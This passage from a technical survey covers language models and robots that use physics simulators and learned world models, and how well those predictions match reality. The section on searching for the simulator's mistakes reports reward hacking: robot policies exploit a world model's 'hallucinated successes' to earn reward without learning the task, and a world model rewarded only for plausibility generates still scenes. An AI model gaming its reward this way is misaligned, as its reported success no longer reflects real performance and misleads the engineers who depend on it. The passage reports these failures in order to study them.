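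More recent models handle experimental procedure much better, at least in one domain. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a standard laboratory problem about heat, using a heat-conduction simulator instead of MuJoCo.

The model receives data from one experiment in which a heater warms the front of a plate made of an unknown material. It can design up to four more experiments, choosing the heater's power, how long it stays on and where the thermometers go. It can also run a simulator of the plate and adjust the material's properties until the simulated temperatures match the measured ones. It then reports how well the plate conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast its back surface loses heat, each with a range that should have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true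 value. The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so Weston and colleagues know the true values exactly.

Several of the tasks contain a procedural trap. In some, the first experiment cannot separate one property from another, so the model must design a better experiment or report a wide range of possible values. In others, the simulator's default settings are too coarse, and the model must refine them before attributing a mismatch to the physics. In a third group, the model must choose the right simulator from several. Astra and the current Claude models scored at or near the maximum on all of these. The tasks differ too much from PhysMent's for a direct comparison, but the scores show that current models can plan a series of measurements and learn from the results.

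On the hardest tasks, where the supplied simulator leaves out some of the physics, more reasoning helped Opus 5.5 a great deal. Its ranges contained the truth 62 per cent of the time at its default reasoning setting and 97 per cent at its second-highest, but the typical amount of text it wrote per task rose from 3,500 to 47,000 tokens. Older and open-weight models gained little or nothing from higher settings. Qwen3.8-27B already wrote about 70,000 tokens per task by default, yet its ranges contained the truth only 38 per cent of the time.

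### Turning motion into concepts

A model that runs its own simulation also has to interpret the output. Recording ten moving balls 200 times a second produces 2,000 positions every second. Mind's Eye reduced such recordings to stock sentences about a few properties chosen in advance. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) instead built up a vocabulary of events for each simulated environment, such as "cushion rebound" for a pool table.

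A person or a language model suggests a label. A language model then writes many short programs that might detect the event in a recording, and an evolutionary search keeps the best ones and varies them. Each program's score is

*ν* = *ρ* + *η* − *λ* − *ψ*.

The first term, *ρ*, is high if recordings with similar motion also have similar patterns of detected events. The second, *η*, rewards a program for detecting something that the existing library doesn't. The last two terms penalise long and slow programs. The finished library has 12 patterns per environment and combines programs from ten separate searches.

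This formula doesn't check whether a program labelled "cushion rebound" detects cushion rebounds, so a program could score well by detecting some other event that happens in similar shots. A later stage checks this indirectly. A language model looks at images of a run and tries to pick its summary from eight options, and the system adjusts how much it relies on each program to make these matches more accurate.

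The resulting descriptions worked better as feedback than pictures alone. In one test, a model had up to ten attempts to pot the nine-ball on a simulated pool table. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 49 per cent of the time when given pictures of its earlier attempts, and 86 per cent when given the first picture and a list of detected events. On two sets of puzzles about falling and colliding objects, success rose from 45 to 56 per cent and from 13 to 22 per cent. Summarising a pool shot took about 960 tokens from event descriptions, compared with about 5,500 from pictures.

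A language model can combine these patterns into new concepts. Given the goal of potting the nine-ball without touching a cushion, it writes a small program requiring that "ball pocketed" occurs for that ball and "cushion rebound" does not. The new goal inherits a test from its parts, just as "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", so the system can check any simulated shot against that test.

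The search over recordings may matter less than it seems. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a library of detectors itself, Qwen3.6-35B used it to pot the ball 73 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent using the evolved library. But without combining ten searches, the evolved library scored about 76 per cent, and results varied enough between trials that its remaining lead over 73 per cent could be chance.

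The learned concepts are also narrower than their names suggest. Memery and Subr learned a separate library for each environment and did not show that a pattern learned in one works in another. Some candidate programs relied on arbitrary thresholds, such as a cue-ball speed above 0.2, and gave nearly the same output for every shot. Others measured speed as the distance an object moved between frames, which was wrong because their environment recorded frames at uneven intervals. Selection removed most of these programs, but a high score didn't guarantee that a program was physically sound.

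### Errors in writing the scene

A simulation, like a Lean proof, is only as reliable as its premises. If a model has wrongly learned that water always expands as it warms, it could write that rule into a simulation of the fridge thermometer, and the design would appear to work.

More often, the error is in the model's program rather than its physics. Prabhudesai and colleagues first tried letting models use MuJoCo as a tool, but gave up because the models often wrote code that did not run or did not match the physics. They later asked an AI agent to build three scenes from real competition problems. The agent built only one successfully when it wrote MuJoCo's file format directly, and its failures included misplaced objects, badly configured joints and missing parts. It built all three, with minor corrections, when it used Sim2Reason's own simpler language. Three scenes are too few to show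 how reliable either method is.

*PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of error on a larger scale, though with models that are now old. Language models wrote programs for a physics engine called Genesis from 1,400 descriptions of scenes. Only 31 per cent of the programs both ran and matched their description at the first attempt. Among 520 faulty programs, the cause was misuse of the engine's commands in 43 per cent, wrong values for quantities such as mass in 28 per cent, wrong conditions at the edges of the scene in 18 per cent, and badly chosen time steps in 7 per cent.

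Experts wrote automated checks of the simulated motion to distinguish programs that simulate the right physics from those that only look convincing. For example, a check might require a bouncing ball's first rebound to reach between 60 and 95 per cent of its starting height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best commercial model tested, passed 24 per cent of these checks, counting programs that failed to run as failures. Small models trained separately to write, correct and refine the code passed 71 per cent when they worked together.

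Newer models still have trouble with a harder version of the task. *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scene and asked them to write the part of the engine that computes motion, such as rising smoke or crumpling cloth. With half an hour per task, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a valid simulation in 82 per cent of cases, but scored at least 60 out of 100 for appearance and physics in only 41 per cent. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 79 and 37 per cent. A model that can use an existing engine avoids most of this difficulty.

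One remedy is to have the AI inspect and repair its simulation. In *Text2Sim (2026)*, one agent plans the scene, four write parts of the code, and a critic uses evidence from the run to check whether the requested event happened. The review *Physical AI (2026)* describes WorldAgent, which checks each step of building and running a scene for objects that overlap, lack support or move before anything causes them to. Using GPT-6 Astra, WorldAgent reduced the worst overlap between objects to about a fifth of what Astra produced without these checks.

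Checks like WorldAgent's catch physically impossible scenes, but not possible scenes that differ from the one in the question. A disc that weighs 3.14 kilograms is physically possible, so it would pass even if the question gave a different weight. Someone still has to compare the scene with the question, just as someone has to compare a theorem checked by Lean with the statement it is meant to express.

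### What each use costs and what it leaves behind

| | Oracle | Teacher | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A short simulation for each question, plus a translator trained beforehand | Many simulations and a training run, then no simulation | Several simulations and many turns of reasoning for each question |
| What the model keeps | Nothing | Changes to its internal numbers | Nothing, unless the system saves its findings |
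| Typical translation error | The scene differs from the question, so the hint is misleading | The description of a part doesn't match its code | The scene or answer key conflicts with the question |

Simulations can take very little computing time. Liu and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a two-second collision in 0.67 seconds on one graphics card. When a model runs experiments, its own reasoning costs far more than the simulations, partly because it has to process the whole conversation again at every turn. In Weston and colleagues' harder tests, the charge for the model ranged from about 1 cent per task for Claude Haiku 5.5 at its default setting to $5.55 for Fable 5.2 at its highest. Fable did slightly worse at that setting than at its default, which cost $1.56 per task, usually because it had run into the limit on how much text it could process.

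Training takes more work at the start, but afterwards the model can answer without running a simulation. How well the learning carries over to new problems depends on the training. Liu and colleagues trained PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, on questions about simple motion. It then answered 70 per cent of simple motion questions correctly, but only about a quarter of projectile questions. The same model without this training, when given simulation results, scored at least 75 per cent on every kind of scene. Sim2Reason's gains carried over to real exam problems, perhaps because it rewarded correct answers and combined its parts in many ways.

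Liu and colleagues avoided most translation errors by writing templates for all 39 tasks and using them to generate 200,000 examples for the translator. That works for questions the templates cover, such as the one about baseballs, but not for unanticipated questions, where a simulation would be most valuable. Experimenting suits those questions better because the model can investigate strange results, as Kimi could have done by checking the blocks' friction.

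A simulation mistake does the most lasting damage when the engine is used to train the model. A misleading hint from the engine spoils one answer, and anyone who reads the hint can find the mistake. If the code for a pulley is wrong in Sim2Reason, training rewards the wrong answer every time that pulley appears, and the trained model repeats the error on questions where there is no simulation to inspect. The same would happen if the code were correct but the engine's physics did not match the world.

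## When can a simulator stand in for the world?

Suppose two balls the size of a baseball fall 50 metres, and one is twice as heavy as the other. A physics engine that leaves out air gives both the same time, √(2*h*/*g*), or 3.19 seconds. In real air, drag grows with the square of a ball's speed until, at the terminal speed *v*, it equals the ball's weight. The fall then takes

*t* = (*v*/*g*) · arcosh(exp(*gh*/*v*²)),

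where *h* is the height, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. An ordinary baseball has a mass of 0.145 kilograms and a drag coefficient of about 0.4. Its terminal speed is about 37.5 metres per second, and it lands after 3.38 seconds. Doubling the mass raises the terminal speed to about 53 metres per second. The heavier ball lands after 3.29 seconds, when the lighter one still has 2.5 metres to fall.

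A simulator can be reliable for one question and misleading for another about the same objects. In the Mind's Eye experiments, GPT-3's answer that the heavier baseball falls faster counted as wrong because the physics engine simulated a world without air. In air the answer would have been right, although GPT-3 reached it through bad algebra. The difference hardly matters for a drop of one metre, because even in air the two balls land within a third of a millisecond of each other.

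### Closing the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the world. Some of it comes from effects the simulator leaves out, such as air resistance. The rest comes from wrong values for quantities such as friction, and from the approximations the simulator makes when it moves objects in small steps.

One remedy is to fit the simulator to real measurements. An engineer drops a real baseball, times the fall, and adjusts the drag coefficient until the simulated time matches. This works well if the engine includes the effect that matters, but otherwise fitting can hide the omission. An engine without air can also produce the correct 3.38 seconds for a 50-metre drop if the engineer lowers gravity from 9.81 to 8.75 metres per second squared. But the simulator then gives the heavier ball the same 3.38 seconds. It also makes a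 one-metre drop too slow (0.48 seconds instead of 0.45) and a 100-metre drop too fast (4.78 seconds instead of 5.05). The engineer would have to time a fall from a second height to expose the mistake, because repeating the 50-metre drop would give the same match.

Another remedy, called domain randomisation, is to vary the simulator's settings while a robot's controller trains in it. Suppose a robot has to slide a cup to a mark on a table. A cup that leaves the gripper at one metre per second travels about 13 centimetres if the coefficient of friction is 0.4, but 25 centimetres if it is 0.2. A controller trained only at 0.4 can learn a single push that works on that table but misses the mark on most others. If the friction changes from one attempt to the next, the controller has to learn a method that works across the range, such as pushing slowly and watching the cup.

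The real table's friction still has to fall within that range, and a wet table, with a coefficient of perhaps 0.1, might not. Randomising also can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out. An engine that doesn't model air will give both balls the same fall time whatever their masses. A wide range may make the controller slower on the real table, because it has to be ready for any table. Engineers can reduce this slowdown by fitting the settings first and then randomising around the fitted values.

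Building a conventional simulation is also slow. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboWorld* that people have to construct the objects, their physics and the surroundings for every new environment, and that the gap between simulation and reality still limits how far anyone can trust the results.

### Simulators learned from video

A world model is a neural network that predicts what happens next, often given an action. It learns to do this from data, without anyone writing down the laws of motion. Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026), a Chinese news feature, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the brain holds a small-scale model of reality. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had an AI system practise a video game inside a "dream" of the game generated by its own learned model.

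World models trained on video can start from a photograph of a real kitchen, and they can handle things that are hard to write equations for. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives liquids and objects that bend or fold as examples. But the physics in these models is spread across billions of learned numbers, so an engineer who finds cups floating in midair can't fix this by correcting a line of code for gravity.

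Google DeepMind released Genie 4, one of the best-known world models, in October 2026. According to the company's *Genie 4* page, a user describes a scene or supplies a picture, then moves through the resulting world and changes it with further instructions while it runs. The page also lists limitations. Objects can change or drift, more noticeably as a session goes on or when the user moves around. Interactions among several independent agents are still hard to simulate, and the model doesn't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. It supports about a minute of continuous interaction. Such a simulator might be useful for checking whether a robot can reach a shelf, but not whether it can tidy a room.

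Google DeepMind is also trying Genie 4 with robots. In its example, a language model writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. If the purpose is to test the plan, these captions could skew the result. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, found that text descriptions made their own world model follow a robot's movements less faithfully, because the model could generate what the words described instead of what the action would cause. Given the caption "the robot picks up the cup", it might show a successful grip where the real one would have missed. To avoid this, they gave every robot video the same uninformative caption.

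*PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides simulation between two networks. A language model takes the current scene and an instruction and produces a timed description of what happens next. A second network, trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of video clips, turns the description into video. For a surfing scene, the description specifies when the surfer stands up and which way they turn, and the video network generates the detailed motion of the wave and the surfer.

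Chen and colleagues tested PAN 2 on 300 scenes by asking yes-or-no questions about the videos it generated. In one kind of test, a character has to unfold a stool before reaching a jar on a high shelf, so a video that skips the stool is wrong even if the character gets the jar. Another AI model answered most of the questions, and its verdicts correlated with those of human annotators. PAN 2 passed 84.5 per cent of the checks overall but only 76.9 per cent of those about obeying the laws of physics. The physics score had peaked at 79.1 per cent partway through training, before the stages that favoured attractive, lively footage and videos that people prefer.

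Long plans were much harder. PAN 2 simulated 75.1 per cent of individual steps correctly, but it got every step right in only 34.0 per cent of plans. That was still the highest full-plan score among the six models tested. Errors compound from step to step, as they do in long chains of reasoning.

### Predicting images or predicting states

Much of what a camera records is irrelevant to a robot's task. When a robot reaches for a cup beside an open window, a model that predicts images has to predict how every leaf on the tree outside will move, which nobody could know. AMI Labs, a company chaired by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, builds models that predict a compressed state of the scene instead. The company's *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) explains that data from cameras and other sensors are noisy, and that a model can learn abstract representations that leave out the unpredictable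 details.

Compressed states are much quicker to predict than images, which matters when a robot has to compare many possible actions. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts compressed states, took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while planning with generated images took about 4 minutes under comparable conditions.

Planning far ahead is harder because errors build up with every predicted step. AMI Labs' *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several such models. French Tech Journal (2026) explains that each level predicts further ahead than the one below and passes it a subgoal. For example, the top level might choose a doorway, and the bottom level the movements that lead there. With three levels, success at a maze task rose from 18 to 73 per cent. The maze was simulated, so the result is evidence of better planning but little evidence about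 whether the predictions would hold for a real robot.

Chen and colleagues defend models that predict images because people can inspect the results. Anyone can see a cup floating in a video, and a program can compare the video with what a camera later records. These checks don't work on a list of numbers that stands for "cup in the air" unless someone builds a way to translate it back, so Chen and colleagues left models that predict only such compressed states out of their comparison. Compression can also discard information the model later needs. If a model has learned to ignore cables because they rarely affected its training scenes, it can't predict that an unplugged lamp will stay dark.

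The faster approach therefore suits a robot that must choose among hundreds of movements, while the visual one suits a person deciding whether to believe a surprising prediction. PAN 2's written descriptions also let a reader check whether a mistake was already in the planned events or appeared only in the drawing.

### Testing world models against real robots

A convincing video could still be wrong about what a real robot would do. Several teams have tested this by using a world model to predict how well different robot policies perform. A policy is the program, now usually a neural network, that chooses a robot's next movement from its camera images.

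Tu and colleagues took six policies that other researchers had already run on real robots and used the same 90 sessions for each, 540 in all. Their world model, HF-WM, generated a video of each session from its first image and the robot's recorded movements. GPT-5 then judged from the video whether the robot had completed its task. On average, the predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 2.4 percentage points.

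This test used recorded movements, so it missed the errors that can arise when a policy reacts to a flawed image. If HF-WM put a cup slightly too far to the left, the robot's hand still moved as it had in reality. Jeon and colleagues' world model, RoboWorld, ran eight policies live. Each policy looked at a generated image and chose a movement, the world model generated the next image, and this continued for 30 seconds. A mistake in one image could therefore affect everything that followed. Across 4,186 runs, the policies' scores closely matched their standing on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots.

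Yin and colleagues also ran policies live in PlayWorld, a world model. The tasks for their 18 policies included putting a toy bear into a bowl, stacking blocks and folding a towel.

| World model | Policies | How the policies took part | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF-WM | 6 | Recorded movements | 0.983 |
| RoboWorld | 8 | Live | 0.989 |
| PlayWorld | 18 | Live | 0.877 |

PlayWorld's lower correlation doesn't show that it is a worse simulator, because Yin and colleagues ran each policy just 20 times on the real robot. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured rate over 20 attempts will typically be off by about 11 percentage points by chance, so even a perfect simulator would not have matched the measurements exactly. Jeon and colleagues found that their own correlation rose as they included more trials.

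How the results are scored matters too. RoboWorld sometimes made an object vanish, and a judge who recorded only success or failure would have counted this as the policy's failure. Jeon and colleagues instead had GPT-4o score each run from 0 to 5, giving credit for progress made before the video went wrong. Agreement between the two rankings of policies was 0.970 with these scores and 0.922 with success or failure alone.

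They also edited the starting images so that the robots appeared to be in places such as a spacecraft, a mine and an operating theatre. The policies' scores in these scenes still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena results, which came from ordinary surroundings. Changing the scenery therefore hardly affected which policies scored well in the world model. But no robot had worked in a real spacecraft, so the result doesn't show whether the same policies would do well in orbit, where dropped objects don't fall.

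The developers of each world model ran these tests themselves. Science and Technology Daily reports that the field has no agreed benchmark for comparing world models. It also reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reviewed 102 public benchmarks for robots, world models and related systems, and found that some of the people who build the tests also compete in them.

### Why correlation is not accuracy

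Suppose three robot policies really succeed 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time, and a simulator predicts 60, 70 and 80 per cent. The correlation between the predicted and real rates is 1, because each prediction is exactly 50 plus half the real rate, but the predictions are too high by 40, 30 and 20 points. The simulator can therefore be used to pick the best of the three policies, but not to decide whether the first is good enough to load a dishwasher. It predicts that this policy will fail on two tries in five, when it will really fail on four.

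The average error that Tu and colleagues report is thus more informative than their correlation, at least for policies like the six they tested. RoboWorld rates progress from 0 to 5, so a close match with the leaderboard supports its ranking of policies but doesn't show how often any of them would succeed.

A simulator can predict the overall success rate accurately and still be wrong about individual attempts. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested a world model on 240 attempts, of which 96 had succeeded. The model predicted 97 successes, but 12 of those were failures and it missed 11 real successes, so it was wrong about 23 attempts. These errors nearly cancelled out in the total, but they would matter to an AI system that used the simulator to find out whether one particular grip works.

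### Invented successes

World models often generate videos in which a robot succeeds when it should have failed. For example, a gripper closes on empty air beside a carrot, and the carrot rises with it anyway. Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success" and found it to be the most common failure in models trained on human demonstrations. People who demonstrate a task to a robot nearly always complete it, so the training videos seldom show what happens after a missed grasp.

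Tu and colleagues measured the bias by using a separate network to infer the robot's movements from each generated video, then comparing these with the movements the model was supposed to show. OSCAR, the best earlier model on this measure, had a mismatch of 0.45 for successful attempts and 0.71 for failed ones. HF-WM, which Tu and colleagues trained to handle failures, had mismatches of 0.33 and 0.34.

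Training a simulator on more failures can help it predict them. For PlayWorld, one AI model suggested tasks and another controlled a real robot arm that attempted them, for up to eight hours without supervision. Oddly worded instructions often made the robot fumble, which Yin and colleagues wanted. Compared with six hours of human demonstrations, six hours of this play reduced the visual error in predictions of missed grasps from 0.080 to 0.066, but barely changed it for successful grasps (0.084 to 0.082).

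DreamTrue reduces invented successes without new robot recordings. Li and colleagues shifted where the gripper ended up in recorded movements, so that it might miss. No real video exists of these altered movements, but people can spot some mistakes without one, such as a carrot rising on its own. People marked such defects in tens of thousands of generated videos, and the researchers trained another model to detect them. They then used that model to reward the world model for videos without visible defects.

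In a test with 160 altered movements, DreamTrue reduced the share of videos in which objects responded implausibly to the robot from 48 to 6 per cent. Three people judged each video without knowing which model had produced it. The best alternative, GE-Sim 2.0, produced 12 faulty videos (7.5 per cent) to DreamTrue's 10, so DreamTrue's lead is small.

Li and colleagues then asked whether more plausible videos lead to more accurate predictions about policies. They ran four policies on three tasks that need two arms, such as handing over a block.

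| | Ctrl-World, an earlier model | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rates | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Failures predicted as successes, out of 144 | 26 | 12 |
| Successes predicted as failures, out of 96 | 13 | 11 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer invented successes. But the comparison is between two different models, and DreamTrue's developers had also corrected the camera positions in its training data and included recordings from the test environment. The reward for defect-free videos may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

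The "real" outcomes in this table came from RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, not from robots. The 7.1 points therefore measure the gap between two simulations. If RoboTwin models friction incorrectly, a world model that matches it perfectly will have the same error.

Li and colleagues also note that their method relies only on what the cameras show. If the gripper hides the carrot, a video of the robot catching it and a video of the robot missing it may look equally plausible. The model that recognises defects could then reward the wrong video.

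### Searching for the simulator's mistakes

A simulator becomes less trustworthy when an AI system uses it to search for the best result. Suppose the system compares 1,000 ways of gripping a cup, each of which would succeed half the time in the real world. The simulator's estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The grip that looks best will have an estimated success rate of about 82 per cent. If the system had compared only ten grips, the highest estimate would have been about 65 per cent. Comparing more grips raises the highest estimate without changing the real success rate of 50 per cent.

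A program doesn't need luck to exploit a gap in a simulator. If an engineer asks it to make a space capsule lighter and tests each design in a physics engine that doesn't model air, the program will remove the parachute, since it adds weight and never slows the fall. Someone who had only looked at simulated capsules with parachutes might not have noticed that the air was missing.

The same thing happens when a robot policy trains inside a world model. Yin and colleagues took policies that had seen fewer than ten demonstrations and trained them further entirely in simulation, rewarding apparent progress. Training in PlayWorld raised success on the real robot by up to 65 per cent. In a world model built only from human demonstrations, the gains were smaller and training became unstable. The policy learned to exploit cases where the model showed success instead of failure, and its success rate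 on the real robot fell. If the model shows a carrot rising by itself, for example, the policy can earn the reward without learning to grip the carrot.

Training a world model can go wrong in a similar way. Tu and colleagues gave HF-WM one reward for physically plausible videos and another for videos that matched the robot's movements. With only the first reward, the model tended to generate scenes in which the robot ignored its instructions or almost nothing moved, since a still scene is physically plausible. With only the second, the robot moved correctly but the objects did not behave plausibly. HF-WM did best with both rewards.

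A light search is less risky but may also help less. In another experiment, a policy proposed four short movements at a time, HF-WM predicted the result of each, and the robot made the one with the best predicted result. Across 90 tasks, also run in a simulator, success rose from 27.8 to 30.0 per cent.

Testing the search's best results in reality reduces the risk of being misled by them. The estimate of 82 per cent for the best-looking grip is misleading because the search selected the grip for its high estimate, but 20 attempts with a real cup give a new estimate that the selection didn't affect. If the grip fails more often than predicted, its failures show where the simulator needs correcting. Running the grip in a second simulator is cheaper than real trials and exposes mistakes that the two simulators don't share. It can't expose the mistakes they do share, so if both leave out air,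 both will make the same error about the parachute.

### Simulating societies and markets

Everything so far concerns objects that obey known laws and can be reset. Tu and colleagues could compare HF-WM with 540 real sessions. A government checking a simulation of a pension reform has only one country, and it can't return everyone to the age of 40 and try again. It can check whether the simulation reproduces the past, but many simulations will do so for different reasons, just as two explanations fitted the umbrella seller's ledger. A good fit may conceal the wrong mechanism, as it did with the engine that matched one fall by weakening gravity. A drop from a second height could expose that engine's error, but the government may have no equivalent test.

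People also react to predictions, unlike physical objects. If a central bank publishes a simulation predicting that a certain bank will fail on Friday, customers may withdraw their savings on Thursday and cause the failure. The forecast then looks accurate even if the bank was sound. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it describes, as when a simulation predicts a shortage of masks and factories make enough extra masks to avoid it.

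A new policy can change the habits that a simulation derives from old data. Suppose records from when the main bridge was free show that drivers choose the shortest route, and a simulation built on this rule predicts how much a toll on the bridge will raise. Once the toll exists, the rule no longer holds for everyone, because some drivers will take a longer route or travel by train.

Researchers can use language models to simulate people without writing such rules. A researcher gives each copy of a model a description of a person, then asks it how that person would vote or what they would buy. But Chlapanis and colleagues found that models mention feelings less often than people do and resemble one another more than they resemble people. A town's simulated residents might discuss the costs of a hospital closure sensibly but underestimate how frightened or angry the real residents would be.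 Giving each simulated resident a different age and job wouldn't necessarily help, because the same model would be answering for all of them.

Checking these simulations against history is also difficult because the model's training data may include the outcome. If a model is asked to predict how voters reacted to a tax in 2019, its simulated voters could match the real ones because that data included the result, even if the model can't otherwise predict how people respond to taxes. A fair test needs an outcome that can't be in the training data, such as the results of an unpublished survey or an event after training ended.

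Sometimes a real experiment can test a simulation. A government can offer free welding training to unemployed people in ten randomly chosen towns and compare the results with the simulation's predictions. This checks how individuals respond, but not how a whole market does. A few hundred new welders will hardly affect welders' wages, but training every unemployed person in the country might lower them.

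## What does feedback from sensors and actions add?

Changing one thing and observing what follows can reveal causes that are hidden in a record of other people's choices. A robot arm can run such a test every minute by trying a new grip, while a government can try out a training scheme in a few towns only every few years.

Suppose a robot learns to carry mugs by watching people. Half the mugs are full, but the robot can't see inside them. People grip 90 per cent of full mugs firmly, but only 10 per cent of empty ones. A full mug spills on 10 per cent of trips with a firm grip and 30 per cent with a light one. An empty mug never spills.

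| How the grip is chosen | Spills with a firm grip | Spills with a light grip |
|---|---|---|
| People choose | 0.9 × 0.10 = 9% | 0.1 × 0.30 = 3% |
| The robot tosses a coin | 0.5 × 0.10 = 5% | 0.5 × 0.30 = 15% |

To a robot that only watches, firm grips seem to cause spills, because nine in ten firmly held mugs are full. When the robot carries the mugs itself and tosses a coin to choose its grip, half the mugs in each group are full, and the firm grip spills less often. Statisticians write the probability of a spill among the firm grips the robot watched as P(spill | firm), and the probability when the coin chooses a firm grip as P(spill | do(firm)), where "do" means that something set the grip regardless of its usual causes. As with the umbrella seller's ledger, more records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the second probability, although a watcher who knew which mugs were full could calculate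 it.

The coin toss matters as much as carrying the mugs, because a robot that sensed each mug's weight and gripped the heavy ones harder would reproduce the misleading pattern in its own records.

Acting can also matter for learning to use sight. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in darkness, apart from sessions in a carousel where one kitten walked and its harness pulled another along in a basket, so that both saw much the same things. Afterwards the walkers reached out their paws to meet an approaching surface and avoided an apparent drop, while the passengers mostly did not until they had spent some time moving freely. The tests measured how well the kittens used sight to guide movement, which is a very different ability from abstract reasoning.

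### Choosing a step that can work here

A language model that has never used a particular robot can suggest things the robot can't do. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it might recommend a vacuum cleaner. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by restricting the model to a list of skills the robot had already learned. Their system, SayCan, multiplies two numbers for each skill. One is the language model's estimate that the skill is a useful next step, and the other is a learned estimate that the skill will succeed from the robot's present position. With invented numbers for a spill, and no sponge in the robot's hand, the calculation might be:

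| Skill | Useful next | Will succeed here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the table | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The language model scores wiping highest, but the robot goes to find a sponge. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the plan and scores every skill again, continuing this way until "done" has the highest score.

The estimates of success come from reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 when it failed, so a network that predicts the reward from the robot's camera image is predicting the chance of success. The prediction has to be roughly right. If the predicted chance of wiping successfully had been above 0.45, the robot would have started wiping with an empty hand.

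In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84 per cent of 101 instructions and carried out 74 per cent. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. Without the estimates of success, the language model chose a correct plan only 67 per cent of the time. The gap was widest for 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as "Put the coke on the counter" when the robot may already be holding the can. SayCan planned 64 per cent of these correctly, compared with 18 per cent for the language model alone.

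SayCan checks the robot's surroundings before each step, but its language model receives no feedback on whether the previous step worked. If the robot drops a sponge, the plan still lists it as picked up.

### Telling the planner what happened

In a closed loop, a system observes the result of each action and uses it to choose the next. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) closed the loop with text. After each action, other software reported whether it had succeeded or which objects were in view by adding a line to the language model's prompt. The language model was not trained further.

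The experiment used a robot arm on a table, with random errors added to its movements so that it would sometimes miss. The arm attempted each task ten times with each kind of feedback.

| What the language model was told | Finished a stack of three blocks | Sorted fruit from bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in view, once at the start | 20% | 20% |
| Objects in view, after every step | 40% | 50% |
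| Whether each step succeeded | 40% | 40% |
| Both, after every step | 100% | 80% |

Without success reports, the model didn't retry a missed grasp, and without updated object lists, it left out objects that had been hidden at the start.

In 120 trials in SayCan's kitchen, SayCan completed 31 per cent of tasks, the version with success reports 49 per cent, and the version with both kinds of report 60 per cent. Much of the difference came from trials in which people deliberately made the robot's actions fail. In those trials, SayCan completed none of the tasks that involved drawers or moving around the kitchen, while the version with both kinds of report completed 44 per cent of the drawer tasks and 75 per cent of those that involved moving around. But a person supplied the list of objects, so part of the gain depended on human eyesight, which was better than the robot's.

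The reports could change the plan itself. In one demonstration, the robot had to put any two blocks in a bowl and failed to lift a purple one. Given the hint that the block was too heavy, the language model proposed finding a lighter one. Sometimes the model ignored the feedback and proposed using objects that weren't there.

### From sentences to movements

In both systems, the language model is connected to the world only through sentences. If the success report contains only the word "failed", the model has no information that the sponge is stuck to the sink. A vision-language-action model doesn't have this bottleneck, because it takes in images and instructions and outputs movements. Engineers usually start with a model trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of people operating robots. According to *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), such models either produce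 movements piece by piece, as a language model produces words, or generate them as continuous motion.

Large companies now release these models every few months. In July, Google DeepMind announced that it was teaching robots to control their whole bodies and work in teams (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*), although *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported that dexterity still lagged. In November, the company introduced a successor with better dexterity, reliability and safety (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). NVIDIA's GR00T, a model for humanoid robots, learns from recordings of human motion, simulated episodes and demonstrations on real robots (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026).

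A model that only imitates demonstrations can at best do as well as the demonstrators, and small errors take it into situations they never showed. Practice can correct the mistakes the robot actually makes. The company Physical Intelligence, which has since released a more general model called *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), gives a detailed account of such practice in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). Its method, Recap, repeats three steps:

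1. The robot attempts a task, such as folding a shirt, and a person labels the attempt a success or a failure. An operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns from all the attempts to predict how many moments of work remain until success. It treats failure as a very long delay.
3. The robot's model trains on good and bad movements alike, each labelled according to whether it brought success closer than expected.

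The label in step 3 depends on a quantity called the advantage. If every moment of work costs 1, and *V* is minus the number of moments still expected, the advantage of *N* moments of movement is

*A* = −*N* + *V*(after) − *V*(before).

Suppose the network predicts that a task will take 100 more moments, and the robot then makes a movement that takes ten. If the network now predicts 80 more, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the movement saved time. If a sleeve snags and the prediction rises to 130, the advantage is −40. The robot's model is trained on movements labeled with the text "Advantage: positive" if they score above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot is later put to use, its instructions always include the positive label.

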